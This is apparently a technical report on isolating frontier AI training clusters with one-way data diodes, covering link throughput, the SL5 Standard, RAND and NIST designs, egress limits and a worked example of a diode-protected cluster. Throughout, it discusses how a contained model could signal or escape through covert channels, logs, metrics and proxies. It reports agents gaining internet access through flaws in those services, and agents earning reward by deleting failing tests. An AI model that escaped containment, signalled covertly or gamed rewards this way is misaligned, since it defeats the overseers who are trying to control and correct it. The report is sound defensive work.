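
Certification also doesn't guarantee delivery. Arbit Cyber Defence Systems states that its policy covers which flows may occur, but not whether data entering the module will come out at the other end. A certified diode could still feed a receiver that drops packets, so a buyer needs evidence of reliable delivery as well as a certificate. That evidence may be hard to get, since Story and den Besten note that commercial vendors publish no data on the reliability of their products.

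Buyers should also check exactly what the evaluators certified. In a security target from the vendor OPSWAT (2024), the item under evaluation is a software component of an optical diode product. OPSWAT could honestly advertise that product as a certified diode, but the certificate would support a different claim from Arbit's.

### From one gigabit to a petabyte

A training cluster might need to bring in a petabyte of data, which is 8 million times as much as Story and den Besten sent in one trial. At 1 Gbit/s this takes 8 million seconds, or about 93 days, before any redundancy. The table gives the time at higher speeds and with extra data:

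| Link speed | No redundancy | 50% repair data | Everything sent twice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 Gbit/s | 93 days | 139 days | 185 days |
| 10 Gbit/s | 9.3 days | 13.9 days | 18.5 days |
| 100 Gbit/s | 22 hours | 33 hours | 44 hours |

The tested programs would take longer. At their fastest reliable settings, lidi would need about 149 days to transfer a petabyte and pydiode about 218 days, although part of that time is a fixed delay per transfer that a long stream would avoid.

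A gigabit link is therefore too slow for bulk training data, though it might be enough for software updates. The highest speed of any diode with a public Common Criteria certificate appears to be 10 Gbit/s, which both the Arbit and Fox diodes reach.

Vendors advertise higher speeds. Owl Cyber Defense's *next gen high speed data diode solutions* (2025) claims one-way transfers at up to 100 Gbit/s, and the company's *Why High-Assurance Environments Choose Owl Data Diodes* lists two competitors at 10 Gbit/s. Owl's *Owl Talon Torrent* describes the hardware as based on a field-programmable gate array, a chip whose circuits engineers configure after manufacture, so a buyer would want to know whether anyone could reconfigure it from the protected side. The Fox diode has no programmable logic to reconfigure. Patton's *SFP Data Diodes* lists a simpler-looking 100 Gbit/s module that combines four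 25 Gbit/s channels and has a single optical opening. These are the companies' own figures, and no public certificate seems to cover either product at 100 Gbit/s.

A developer may not have to rely on these bench tests, because Sentyron's conditions allow several diodes between the same two networks as long as they all point the same way. Ten certified 10 Gbit/s units side by side could therefore carry 100 Gbit/s in total, though software would have to divide the data among them and reassemble it.

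The receivers are a bigger worry than the optics, because almost all the loss in the bench tests came from receiving programs that fell behind. The results at 1 Gbit/s therefore don't carry over to faster links. Linux's default buffer of 213 kB holds about 1.7 milliseconds of data at 1 Gbit/s but only 17 microseconds at 100 Gbit/s, so a pause that did no harm in the tests could cause heavy packet loss. To reduce the loss, administrators can enlarge the buffer or spread the load over many receiving servers, but there are no published tests of either measure at this scale.

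Long runs may also expose faults that short trials miss. When Story and den Besten repeatedly sent 1 Tbit streams between the Mac minis, the operating system crashed after 35, 48 and 71 hours. A training cluster would use different hardware, but transferring a petabyte at 1 Gbit/s would take three months.

Small failure rates add up over large transfers. If 99.99% of one-gigabit pieces arrive intact, about 800 pieces in a petabyte will fail. Even a perfect score in 10,000 trials doesn't rule out a higher failure rate than that. A program with a true failure rate of 0.03%, which would mean 2,400 failed pieces per petabyte, would get through 10,000 trials without a failure about one time in twenty. The rates also vary between experiments. With the same settings, the bare program failed 5 times in 10,000 in one batch and 19 times in another.

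The loss of 800 pieces of 125 MB each, a total of 100 GB or 0.01% of the petabyte, would hardly affect a collection of web text, but a software package with a missing piece may not install.

If someone carried a list of the failed pieces from the receiver to the sender, that list would be a message out of the cluster. Eight hundred piece numbers take up about 2 kB, and a model that controlled the receiver could choose which pieces to report as missing. Sending the entire petabyte a second time avoids this problem. If failures in the two passes were independent, the chance that at least one piece failed both times would be about 8%. The second pass would take less than a day at 100 Gbit/s.

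## Published designs for isolated AI facilities

Bench tests and certificates cover a single link, but a developer would also need a plan for the building, machines and people around it. Nobody has published such a plan for training a frontier model behind data diodes. Two plans come close. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) covers training but does not require diodes. *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026), from the US research institute RAND, includes diodes, but only to protect models that have finished training. Both are expert designs on paper, and there is no public record of anyone testing either on a frontier training run.

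### The SL5 Standard

Security Level 5 (SL5) is a standard of protection meant to withstand the top-priority operations of the most capable states. RAND introduced the term in its 2024 report *Securing AI Model Weights*. The SL5 Task Force, a non-profit founded in March 2025, is turning the standard into requirements that a company could build to. The task force thanks security staff at Anthropic and OpenAI for contributing to its document, but this does not mean that either company endorses or follows the standard.

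Version 0.1, a preliminary draft from March 2026, assumes an adversary comparable to 1,000 people whose expertise is years ahead of anything public. They can spend years and up to $1 billion on the operation, and they can use a state's infrastructure. The main use case is a laboratory close to fully automating its own AI research. The task force wants laboratories to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, so this version concentrates on things that take years to arrange, such as buildings and chips.

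The SL5 Network is the outer layer of the design, where a company develops, trains and internally uses its models. It has no connection to outside networks, and all its hardware sits in physically hardened rooms that allow no wireless devices. The network contains Weight Enclaves, smaller groups of machines that hold the weights of the most sensitive models. Training and any other work that needs direct access to the weights take place in an enclave.

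An enclave runs only software that staff have tested and cryptographically signed, and nobody may write code interactively inside it. Research experiments that a model writes and runs take place outside the enclave, in confined environments on the wider SL5 Network. RL would presumably have to work the same way. The model would write a command inside the enclave, a sandbox outside would run it, and the output would come back in. This keeps unreviewed code away from the weights, but it needs two-way traffic across the enclave's boundary, so a diode alone would not work.

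Thiergart and colleagues nevertheless call the enclaves "air-gapped subnetworks", the loose usage OpenAI has complained about. The outer network is closer to a true air gap, although it may span several sites, including city offices, joined by encrypted lines. Each connection between sites must have at least two encryption devices in a row, from different manufacturers, so that a flaw in one product doesn't expose the traffic. Encryption hides the contents of messages, but someone tapping the line might still see when data flows and how much. A model able to influence that traffic could perhaps use it to send signals.

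Enclaves are not allowed to connect directly to each other over a network. Staff must carry large files between them, such as copies of the weights, on encrypted physical media. This would make it hard to train one model across several sites. Thiergart and colleagues suggest, as a speculative example, that sites doing RL could exchange weight updates once a day on such media. They leave open whether any long-distance line could be secure enough to use instead.

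Some of the hardware doesn't exist yet either. The standard calls for accelerators that can block the host computer's access to their memory without relying on the host, but Nvidia's Blackwell chips still depend on the host's processor for this. A company probably couldn't fully comply today, even if it accepted the cost.

### What the standard requires at the boundary

The text of the standard never mentions diodes. Its communications controls forbid external connections, isolate the enclaves, limit how much data leaves them and require encryption between sites. One-way hardware appears only in a passage quoted from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which lists it among several ways to control the flow of information.

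Before new data reaches the internal systems, staff must hold it in a physically separate staging zone. Software screens the data there for malicious content, and people review what the software flags. The standard doesn't specify how approved data then moves from the staging zone to the internal systems. Staff could carry it on drives or send it through an inbound diode.

A diode would serve the purpose of this rule, but it may not satisfy the ban on external connections. If the staging zone is on the internet, a diode from there into the SL5 Network is still a network connection to the outside, even though it is one-way. Under this version, the company's own chief security officer can certify its facilities, so that officer might decide whether the diode is allowed. Thiergart and colleagues themselves question how much assurance such self-certification gives.

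They also say that no known screening method reliably detects poisoned training data or other adversarial content from a sophisticated attacker, and they list this as an open research problem. As Biba's model implies, a diode would not help with this problem.

The standard classifies a model that sabotages research or tries to copy itself out as a kind of insider threat, but says this version includes no measures specific to misaligned AI because defences against states overlap substantially with those needed against such a model. This argument is reasonable for theft over the network, since removing a physical connection blocks both a model and a spy from using it. It is less convincing for what a model might do inside the SL5 Network, where code it wrote would run on machines connected to many others.

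One requirement does address what the model itself might do. Racks that process the most sensitive models need radio shielding, partly because an advanced model might communicate by varying its machines' electromagnetic emissions. The shielding must weaken signals between 1 kHz and 10 GHz by 100 decibels, a factor of 10 billion in power.

### Egress bandwidth limits

Since traffic has to cross the enclave's boundary both ways, the standard protects the weights there with an egress bandwidth limit. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, argued for such limits in a 2024 post, *Preventing model exfiltration with upload limits*. He pointed out that weights are much larger than the emails or source code that defenders usually protect. A developer might therefore be able to cap uploads tightly enough to keep the weights in while still selling the model's answers.

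Anthropic announced preliminary egress limits in May 2025, when it tightened security for Claude Opus 4. This shows that a frontier developer finds such limits workable in some form. But Anthropic gave no figure for the limits in the announcement, and it intended them to prevent theft of the model's weights, not to contain a model during training.

A file of S bytes takes T seconds to leave over a link limited to R bits per second, where:

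T = 8S / R

The table applies this to three files.

| Limit | 1 TB of weights | 10 MB of research code | 1 kB message |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 Gbit/s | 2.2 hours | 0.08 s | 0.008 ms |
| 1 Mbit/s | 93 days | 80 s | 8 ms |
| 10 kbit/s | 25 years | 2.2 hours | 0.8 s |

An egress limit protects model weights but does not contain an agent. At 10 kbit/s, the weights would probably be obsolete long before a thief had all of them. But even this tight limit lets out 108 MB a day, or roughly 18 million words of English, which is more than enough to attack an outside server.

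It does little to protect research secrets either, because a key idea might take up only a few pages. The SL5 Standard includes AI research and software among the assets to protect. RAND identifies 44 attack vectors in a separate framework for protecting such algorithmic insights, so a developer would need other defences for these insights.

*Suppressing Side Channels in an Untrusted Data Center via Retrofitted Defenses*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), uses similar arithmetic to argue for tolerating small leaks. At 5 kbit/s, sending out the weights of a model with 70 billion parameters, stored at one byte each, would take more than three years. MIRI adds that such speeds are also too low for secretly training one model across several data centres. Both points seem right, and accepting small leaks could make isolation much cheaper, but neither point applies to containment.

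A developer can't set the limit below the rate at which legitimate data has to leave. Thiergart and colleagues assume that the weights are much larger than the outputs. An enclave that produces a million tokens (fragments of words) per second, at about four bytes each, needs about 32 Mbit/s, which is enough to send out a terabyte of weights in under three days.

Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, estimate that the usual format for streaming chatbot answers adds about 200 bytes to every token. This would raise the bandwidth the same enclave needs to 1.6 Gbit/s, enough for the weights to leave in about 80 minutes. A developer should therefore add this formatting outside the bandwidth-limited boundary. Thiergart and colleagues propose other ways to reduce outbound data, such as removing the model's reasoning from its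 answers before they leave, or sending out only a high-level experiment plan for a weaker model to carry out.

An attacker can also compress the weights first, and reducing them to a quarter of their size would cut the transfer time at 1 Mbit/s from 93 days to 23. Either delay helps defenders only if someone notices the leak. For a terabyte to take a full year to leak, the limit would have to be about 250 kbit/s, or 63 kbit/s with the same compression. The SL5 Standard does not specify what the limit should be.

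The standard requires hardware to enforce the limit, so that even a model controlling every machine in the enclave couldn't raise it. This gives engineers a reliable maximum for one channel in the capacity sum. An inbound diode would reduce that maximum to zero but would also block the commands and answers that the enclave exists to produce.

### RAND's inference data centre

RAND's plan is for inference, which means running a finished model to answer requests, and it aims for the same level of protection as the SL5 Standard. It divides the facility into strictly separate parts and uses data diodes to fix the direction in which data moves. The parts exchange messages under formally verified protocols. Formal verification is a mathematical proof that a design meets its specification in every case, not only in the cases someone tested.

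An inference service has to receive questions and return answers, so some of its diodes must point outwards, and traffic through the facility as a whole is two-way. The diodes presumably help by forcing every message to follow a fixed route through verified components, and by preventing anyone from sending commands in through the line that carries answers out. This is valuable against hackers but weaker against a hostile model, which writes the answers and could hide messages in them.

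RAND acknowledges that limited connectivity, fixed software and restricted physical access make the design unsuitable for general use. It recommends such facilities for national security, emergency response and pilot projects. It says developers can build them today with proven technologies, but it recommends detailed design and prototyping as the next steps. The claim therefore applies to the components, and combining them in a working facility could still reveal problems.

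The need to keep software unchanged is probably the largest obstacle to using this plan for training. A formal proof applies to one version of a program, so engineers have to check it again whenever the program changes. A service that answers questions can run the same code for months, but researchers who train models change their code and RL environments all the time.

Comer and Young (2026) made closely matching choices in *Roadmap to Secure Data Centers*. The slides, co-written by Steve Comer of RAND, describe how to secure an AI data centre against a nation state. Comer and Young began with the losses they wanted to prevent, listed the steps the facility had to perform, and removed every step and feature it could do without. They concluded that adding security controls to a general-purpose data centre has "limited upside".

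The table compares their choices with the needs of training. Its description of those needs draws partly on *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (Guo and Tomlinson, 2026), a NIST draft that reports daily and sometimes hourly hardware failures in large AI data centres.

| Aspect | Comer and Young's choice | Fit with frontier training |
|---|---|---|
| Availability | Tolerates delays and interruptions | Fairly good, as no customer is waiting, though stopped accelerators waste money |
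| Software and connections | Fixed software, no networking | Poor, as code changes often and new data keeps arriving |
| Design | Custom and special-purpose | Difficult, as training relies on a large stack of shared software |
| Materials | Restricted physical inputs | Difficult, as failed parts need replacing |
| People | Few on site | Difficult, as someone has to replace those parts |

This comparison doesn't rule out training in an isolated facility, but a developer couldn't use RAND's facility for training as designed. Importing data through a diode is the part most likely to carry over to training, because it works the same way whatever the receiving machines do with the data.

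### Recording traffic instead of blocking it

Cankaya and colleagues propose to record everything that enters or leaves a cluster. They have international agreements on AI in mind, under which an auditor might need to check that a data centre's operator has not run undeclared work. Their method relies on hashes. A hash is a checksum designed so that in practice nobody can reconstruct the data from it or find different data that gives the same value. The check has four steps:

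1. A gateway device on every link to the outside computes hashes of the traffic.
2. The auditor receives the hashes, while the operator keeps the data itself.
3. The auditor later picks some hashes and challenges the operator to produce the matching data.
4. A separate, secure facility repeats the declared computations and checks whether they explain that data.

The operator can't substitute innocent data afterwards, because its hash would not match. The auditor never sees the operator's secrets.

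A cheating operator might still hide messages in places the hashes don't cover, such as the spacing between packets or spare fields in their headers. The gateway therefore retimes each packet and overwrites the free header fields with random numbers. The operator and the auditor generate these numbers jointly, so neither can hide a message in them. Passive optical splitters, the same kind of part Story and den Besten used in their $70 diode, let the operator see everything the auditor receives, so the two sides don't need to agree on a processor they both trust.

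Cankaya and colleagues expect a demonstration device to cost about as much as a few months' work by a small team of engineers. Running it could take a lot of storage, because the operator has to keep all the traffic for as long as an agreement requires. At full capacity, a 100 Gbit/s link, which they describe as typical at the edge of a data centre, would carry about a petabyte a day.

By itself, the proposal would do little to contain a model. The gateway records a forbidden packet and sends it on, whereas a diode stops it. If a model attacked an outside server through the gateway, an auditor might be able to prove it, but only after the attack. The record could be more useful on an outgoing link that a developer decides to keep, such as one that carries logs.

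However, it would not reveal every message hidden in those logs. Cankaya and colleagues do not address content that an auditor can't verify, such as temperature readings that a model might use to signal, and rely on rules to limit how much of it may leave. The method is also designed for inference traffic, where an auditor can hope to repeat a computation and compare the answers. Exact repetition is already difficult for inference and would probably be harder for a long RL run.

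### NIST's draft on AI data centres

Guo and Tomlinson's draft of NIST SP 800-239 is the closest of these documents to official guidance. It was published in July 2026 and was open for public comment until 25 September. It covers the computing environment and leaves buildings, power, staff and supply chains to other work. Guo and Tomlinson write that AI data centres still lack established security standards, so they offer a threat analysis and basic recommendations.

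Guo and Tomlinson divide a data centre into four zones, for computing, storage, management and access. The access zone connects the other three to the outside. It checks the identity of users, passes their requests to the models and moves datasets in and out. They recommend strengthening this zone with careful configuration, logging and monitoring, and add that some high-security data centres can limit the rate of traffic in both directions at their gateways.

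The draft does not recommend diodes. It mentions physical air gaps once, as something operators sometimes need to keep training data untainted and legally compliant, rather than to contain a model. It also assumes that training often relies on live outside data. OpenAI recently judged that its models can train without the live internet, so this assumption may not hold for frontier RL, though the draft has to cover many other kinds of data centre.

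Guo and Tomlinson recognise that AI agents can act as "insiders". Their main defence against this is zero trust, which requires every user, device and program to prove its identity and permissions for each request. This could limit a model's movement within a cluster, where a diode at the perimeter has no effect. But software makes most of these checks, so a model that is good at finding flaws could get past them.

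Management hardware is a particular concern for anyone installing a diode. Each server usually contains a baseboard management controller, a small separate processor that lets administrators monitor and restart the machine remotely. It works independently of the server's operating system, has its own network and can change the firmware that starts the machine. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* advises operators to isolate these management networks and give them their highest level of protection.

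In a training cluster behind an inbound diode, the whole management network would have to sit inside the perimeter, including the computers administrators use to reach it. If any of those computers also had an internet connection, a model that took over a management controller might be able to get out through that computer, bypassing the diode.

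## A basic one-way design for a training cluster

A developer who wanted to train a frontier model behind data diodes would have to combine parts of several published plans. The following design illustrates how those parts could fit together. Its staging zone and two-person rules come from Thiergart and colleagues, and its rule for opening incoming files comes from Srinivasan and Vasu. Its one-way link draws on both Story and den Besten and the makers of certified diodes. Nobody is known to have built this design. The sizes and times are illustrative round figures, since there seem to be no public ones for a cluster like this.

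In this example, a single site trains a model with RL. The weights take up 1 TB, and one certified inbound diode runs at 10 Gbit/s.

### What has to cross the boundary

Engineers would start by listing every data flow between the cluster and the outside. If they miss one, someone is likely to add a separate cable for it later, in a hurry.

| Flow | Direction | Rough size | Tolerable delay | Needs a reply? |
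|---|---|---|---|---|
| Datasets | In | 1 PB at the start, then 10 TB a week | Days | No |
| Offline web copy | In | 100 TB at the start, then 1 TB a day | Days | No |
| Software packages | In | 20 TB at the start, then 50 GB a day | Hours | Yes, as installers normally work |
| Patches | In | 10 GB a week | Hours if urgent, otherwise days | Yes, as updaters normally work |
| Research code | In | 10 MB a day | Minutes to hours | No, but its author wants to see results |
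| Time | In | Under 1 kbit/s | Days, with a good clock inside | Yes, in the usual protocol |
| Logins | Both | A few kB each | Seconds | Yes |
| Metrics (such as average reward) | Out | 150 kB a day as a summary | Minutes | No |
| Logs (text records of events) | Out | 1 TB a day | Minutes for alarms, otherwise days | No |
| Fault reports to vendors | Out | 1 kB to 100 MB each | A day or two | Yes, usually advice or a spare part |
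| Checkpoints | Out | 1 TB each | A day | No |
| Finished weights | Out | 1 TB | Days | No |

A checkpoint is a saved copy of a model partway through training. The training software writes checkpoints regularly so that a run can resume after a failure, and nearly all of them stay inside the cluster. The table includes only those that someone outside needs, for example to test the model.

After the initial load, about 2.5 TB a day has to come in. The diode could send all of it twice in a little over an hour, so its speed would not be the main constraint. Checking that much data for hostile content every day is much harder.

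### The zones

The access zone in Guo and Tomlinson's model of a data centre handles users and data transfers in both directions. A strict inbound diode can't carry data both ways, so this design divides the access zone's work among four smaller zones around the cluster.

| Zone | Contents | Links |
|---|---|---|
| Staging zone | Machines that download, scan and sign incoming data | Two-way to the internet, one-way to the import room |
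| Import room | The diode's receiving end and a machine that checks signatures | One-way from the staging zone, two-way to the cluster |
| Cluster | Accelerators, sandboxes, storage, the management network and every service the model uses | Two-way to the other zones inside |
| Reading room | Wired terminals for metrics, logs and results | Two-way to the cluster |
| Release room | A machine that writes encrypted drives, and a safe | Two-way to the cluster, with drives leaving by hand |

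The staging zone is outside the protected perimeter and the other four are inside it. The diode is the only data link that crosses.

As in the SL5 Standard, the servers that hold the weights are separate from those that run the sandboxes. OpenAI adopted a related principle for its research clusters in August 2026. According to *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026), the company's new controls should ensure that one compromised workload or supporting service cannot by itself give access to the internet or to other internal networks. OpenAI still relies largely on software for this. The illustrative design uses software to separate the parts of the cluster from one another and the diode to separate the whole cluster from the internet.

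### Services that move inside

An agent in training sends requests all the time. A diode doesn't interfere with them as long as something inside the perimeter can answer.

Package requests go to a mirror, a server inside the cluster that holds copies of public software packages. Many companies instead use a caching proxy, which keeps the packages it has already fetched and downloads others from the internet on demand. This saves storage, but it puts a machine with an internet connection within the model's reach. In July 2026, OpenAI's models got out through a previously unknown flaw in such a proxy, Campus Technology reported. The mirror therefore has no outward link, and staff have to bring in any package it lacks.

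Name lookup, which translates a website's name into a network address, needs similar treatment. A name server that has no record of a name normally forwards the request to another server further out. The request can carry a message, because anyone can run the server that finally receives it. In a statement in ETV Bharat, OpenAI blamed a name-lookup misconfiguration for the breakout of 20 September. In this design, the name server lists only the machines inside and the sites in the offline web copy, and it rejects every other name. Even if an administrator misconfigured it to forward requests, there would be no cable to carry them out.

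The cluster needs a local identity server to check logins, because an inbound diode would stop it from querying one outside. MPost's *OpenAI Unveils Research Infrastructure Architecture For Secure Training Of Advanced AI Models* (2024) reports that OpenAI's research infrastructure once relied on Azure Entra ID, a Microsoft cloud service, for this check. The developer can send a signed list of new and departing staff through the diode every hour, so that people who leave the company soon lose access. Anyone who forgets a password has to reset it in person.

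Some RL tasks have no mechanical test of success, so a second model, called a grader, scores the answer. The grader must also run inside the perimeter, so the developer has to import its weights and give it some of the cluster's accelerators. The developer cannot use another company's model as a grader unless that company provides the weights. Monitoring also needs compute inside the perimeter. OpenAI estimates that its own monitoring adds roughly 20% to the compute used for the inference it covers, though a developer would need most of this extra compute with or without a diode.

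The usual network time protocol also relies on a request and a reply. Staff could send time signals through the diode with a fixed correction for the delay, or keep an atomic clock inside. The servers mostly need to agree with one another, which they can do even if the inside clock drifts slightly. A satellite receiver would work too, but its antenna cable would cross the perimeter and need the same scrutiny as any other cable that does.

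Some commercial software checks its licence over the internet before it will start. The developer would need versions that accept a licence server inside the isolated network, and should find out which products support this before choosing them.

### Bringing data in

Everything that only has to enter follows the same route:

1. A collecting machine in the staging zone downloads the data and records where it came from.
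2. Scanning software looks for malware and for content meant to corrupt or manipulate a model.
3. Staff examine whatever the software flags, along with a sample of the rest.
4. A separate machine signs the approved batch. For code and patches, two people must approve first.
5. The sending machine transmits the batch through the diode, and does so again that night in case part of it was lost.
6. The receiving machine writes the bytes to disk without opening them, and a second machine checks the signature before anything unpacks the batch.

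The last step follows the order that Srinivasan and Vasu propose for their inference-only terminal. With this order, an outsider who gets unsigned data into the diode can attack only the receiving program and the signature check, both of which can be small.

A hacker who stole the signing key could sign anything. To protect the key, the developer could put a second inbound diode between the collecting machines and the machines that scan and sign. Data would still flow towards the cluster, but a hacker on the internet could not pull the key out over the network. Restricting the sending machine would also be wise. In their tests, Story and den Besten isolated the diode's network connection so that other programs on the computer couldn't send anything through it. They did this to get accurate packet counts, but it would also help to stop data from bypassing the checks.

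Vendors already sell some of these steps together. OPSWAT advertises a product that scans and cleans each file before it crosses an optical diode. A buyer choosing the transfer program separately should check its licence as well as its speed, because Story and den Besten warn that the error correction in lidi, the fastest program they tested, may infringe Qualcomm patents.

Suppose the 2.5 TB that arrives each day consists of 10 million documents and the scanner flags one in 10,000. Staff then have 1,000 documents to review. At two minutes each, that takes about 33 hours, or a full day for five people. Thiergart and colleagues would let an organisation review only a sample of the flagged data, if the sample is large enough to show whether the detector works. They also want the organisation to record which version of the detector screened each item, so that staff can rescan old data when detection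 improves. This seems especially useful behind a diode, since the cluster can run a new detector on all the data it holds without sending anything out.

The offline web copy needs the same screening as other data because stored pages can still contain malicious instructions, as Search Engine Roundtable notes in writing about ChatGPT's offline search. OpenAI also tells ChatGPT customers that the coverage and freshness of stored pages vary by site, language, region and other factors. Both warnings are about ChatGPT, but a training cluster that used stored pages would have the same problems.

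The initial load is a little over a petabyte, and sending it twice would take about three weeks. Staff could instead carry it in on new drives before training starts, as long as the drives go through the same checks and never leave.

### Getting data out

Staff read metrics and logs in the reading room, so most data that leaves the cluster never has to leave the site. This means staff have to work on site. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, has said research groups would essentially have to work inside the data centres, according to UNN's *OpenAI will no longer train its AI models on the open internet*. He doubted the security benefit would justify the cost to a company that did this alone.

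Alarms are harder to handle than routine metrics. OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of detecting worrying activity. For the most serious alerts, it expects staff to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. With no outgoing link, the cluster can't page anyone at home, so people able to investigate an alarm and authorised to pause the run would have to be on site day and night.

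To report a fault, a technician reads the error code from a screen and types it into a form on an office computer outside. A vendor may ask for a 100 MB diagnostic file, but a model that had taken over the server could have written anything into it. Refusing the request and buying a replacement part may be cheaper than inspecting the file. Returning parts carries a similar risk, because circuit boards often contain memory chips that keep data without power. The safest policy is to destroy failed parts on site, although the developer may lose the warranty on them.

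Released checkpoints and finished weights are too large to retype and too sensitive for an ordinary link. They leave the cluster on encrypted drives, and two people must take part at every stage. Thiergart and colleagues propose splitting cryptographic keys for sensitive operations so that no one can act alone. In this design, each of the two custodians could hold half of the key that unlocks the release machine.

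### With or without an outbound diode

The version described so far sends nothing out over a network. A developer with researchers in several cities might want to add a narrow outbound diode for metrics. A serial line that the hardware limits to 300 bit/s would be more than enough for 100 one-byte readings a minute.

| | Inbound diode only | Inbound diode plus outbound metrics |
|---|---|---|
| Network path out for the model | None by design | Up to 300 bit/s |
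| Time to send a 10 kB attack program | No path | Under 5 minutes |
| Time to send 1 TB of weights | No path | About 850 years |
| Who can see metrics | Staff on site | Staff on site and anyone with access to the collector |
| Night alarms | Need a shift on site | Can reach people elsewhere |
| Outside software that reads data from the cluster | None | The collector and whatever it feeds |
| Sentyron's condition that all diodes point the same way | Met | Broken |

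The figures use the line's full capacity because a model that took over the sending machine could fill the line with any data. Even without taking over the machine, the model could influence readings such as the average reward by doing better or worse at its tasks.

The second version also exposes the collector, the machine outside the perimeter that receives the metrics, to attack, because it has to read bytes that a hostile model may have written. OpenAI now requires stronger isolation for software that could be compromised while processing model outputs, which includes the collector's software. If the model found a flaw in that software, it could send a program over the line that would run outside the perimeter with whatever access the collector had.

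Engineers can make such an attack harder by sending only numbers, in messages of fixed length at fixed times, to a collector that only displays them. Logs would be much riskier because they are free text and the programs that process them are complicated. In 2021, a flaw in Log4j, a widely used logging library, let attackers run code on a server by getting it to record a certain line of text.

Some evidence on this choice comes from AI training. Business Standard reported that when OpenAI kept a few outside connections for metrics, logging and authentication, its testing agents gained limited internet access through flaws in almost every one. This shows that people can badly underestimate the risk of a service that seems like routine infrastructure. However, those connections were probably two-way, so a narrow outbound diode might not fail in the same way.

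A collector with no connection to any other network would be fairly safe, since a model that took it over could go no further. But only people who could see its screen could use it, and they could just as well work in the reading room. To be useful to researchers elsewhere, the collector has to be on a network, where an attack on it could do real damage. The collector could also complete a loop back to the inbound diode if it could influence what the staging zone sends.

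The inbound-only version therefore seems the better default for RL with a model that is good at finding exploits. During pretraining, when the model takes no actions, the main worry about an outbound diode is human hackers, and 300 bit/s is far too slow for them to steal the weights. A developer could use the outbound diode in pretraining and physically remove it before RL begins.

### One working day

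Suppose the developer has chosen the inbound-only version, and that the site is well staffed.

At 8:10 an agent working on a weather-forecasting task tries to install a package that the mirror doesn't have. The mirror returns an error within milliseconds, and the agent either manages without the package or fails the task. At 9:00 an engineer in the reading room reviews the failed requests and decides this package is worth adding.

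The name of the package now has to go outside. If staff copied out the agents' requests, a model could use them to send messages, so the engineer picks the package from a catalogue that came in through the diode. If the catalogue has 500,000 entries, each choice carries at most 19 bits. The engineer also checks how long the package has existed, because an accomplice could have published malicious code under a name that the model would request.

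By 9:30 the engineer has left the perimeter and filed the request. A colleague in the staging zone downloads and scans the package, which takes 20 minutes, and another spends an hour reading its installation script. They sign it together at 11:00. The package crosses the diode in under a second and is in the mirror by 11:15, about three hours after the agent asked for it. The agent's attempt at the task ended long before then, but later attempts can use the package.

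At 11:40 a server fails. The training software moves its work to a spare, loads the latest checkpoint from storage inside the boundary and resumes by 11:55. The diode causes no delay because nothing has to cross the boundary. After lunch, two technicians spend an hour replacing the broken server. They go as a pair because Thiergart and colleagues require two authorised people to be present in the protected rooms at all times. An engineer from the vendor could help only under constant escort. One technician then files the fault report from an office outside the boundary, which takes about ten minutes, and the vendor replies by ordinary email.

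At 14:00 a researcher notices that agents are earning points by deleting the tests their programs fail. In the reading room, the researcher rewrites the reward function, the code that turns an outcome into a score. This takes about 40 minutes, including a colleague's review and a trial on stored attempts.

A researcher in a city office would first test the change on a small public model, which takes 20 minutes. A colleague's review takes another 20, and signing and transfer take 10. An operator on site then starts the new version at about 15:00. The extra delay is modest, but the researcher can't see what happened. The operator has to describe the results by phone, and every further mistake adds another hour.

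Review becomes a bottleneck when there are many researchers. According to UNN, an OpenAI security engineer has written that thousands of researchers constantly create, modify and test environments. If 1,000 researchers each made two changes a day and each review took 20 minutes, reviewing would occupy about 90 people full time. Researchers would have to do most of the reviews themselves, and they may be less alert to an attack than a security team.

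At 16:00 a team at another isolated site asks for a checkpoint to test. Two managers take an hour to approve the request. OpenAI was already requiring more than one approval for access to sensitive research resources in 2024, according to MPost. The custodians unlock the release machine, which copies the weights but not the logs or other training records. The machine uses a file format that can hold only numbers, because files in some common formats for AI models can run code when opened.

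Writing 1 TB to a drive at 1 GB per second takes 17 minutes, and reading it back to check the copy takes another 17. The custodians record the drive's serial number, seal it and carry it out together at about 18:00. The team at the other site will destroy the drive after use, because a returned drive could carry unwanted data into the cluster. Finished weights leave the same way, though the decision to release them should take much longer than an hour.

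### Checks before the first run

The building may not match the design drawing, so before training starts, staff have to confirm that the diode is the only data link across the perimeter and that it points inwards.

The first job is a cable inventory. Staff follow every cable that passes through the walls, floor and ceiling, and record both ends, its purpose and who approved it. They have to include cables that carry no training data, such as those for door locks, fire alarms, cameras and cooling. Even a small setup can have several links. In Story and den Besten's test bench, a diode and an ordinary cable connected two computers, and each computer also had its own connection to the campus network.

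Two teams should make the inventory separately, because comparing their lists gives a rough idea of how many cables both have missed. If one team finds a cables, the other finds b, and c appear on both lists, the estimated total is:

N ≈ (a × b) / c

If one team finds 90 cables and the other finds 80, with 72 in common, the estimated total is 100. Together they have found 98, so they have probably missed about two. The method assumes that each team finds cables independently. Both teams would miss a cable behind a sealed panel, so a good result doesn't guarantee a complete list.

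Many circuit boards include Wi-Fi or Bluetooth, and building equipment may contain a mobile-phone modem. Thiergart and colleagues allow staff either to remove wireless hardware or to disable it. Removal is much better when the adversary is a model, because the model might be able to turn a disabled radio back on. The SL5 Standard also bans cameras, microphones and video-conferencing equipment from the protected rooms.

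Staff must then remove every remote-management link that crosses the perimeter. Storage systems and power equipment often come with a service connection that lets the vendor log in. The servers' own management network can remain because this design keeps it entirely inside the perimeter.

The inspection depends on the type of diode. In a home-made diode like Story and den Besten's, an inspector checks that no fibre leaves the receiver's transmit port and that the loop at the sender returns only the sender's own light. Some transceivers send and receive over the same fibre using different colours of light, so a single fibre doesn't prove that a link is one-way, and the inspector also has to identify the exact transceiver model. For a certified diode, staff compare the seals and serial numbers with the maker's records. Thiergart and colleagues recommend X-rays, material analysis and electrical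 tests for critical hardware in general. A developer could also buy several diodes and take one apart.

Finally, staff test whether anything can get back through the diode or out by another route:

1. Turn off the sender's transmitter and measure the light arriving at its receive port. In the home-made design there should be none. With the Fox diode, which returns a steady light by design, the test is whether anything done on the receiving side makes that light vary.
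2. Give testers full control of the machines inside, and switch off every firewall and software restriction there.
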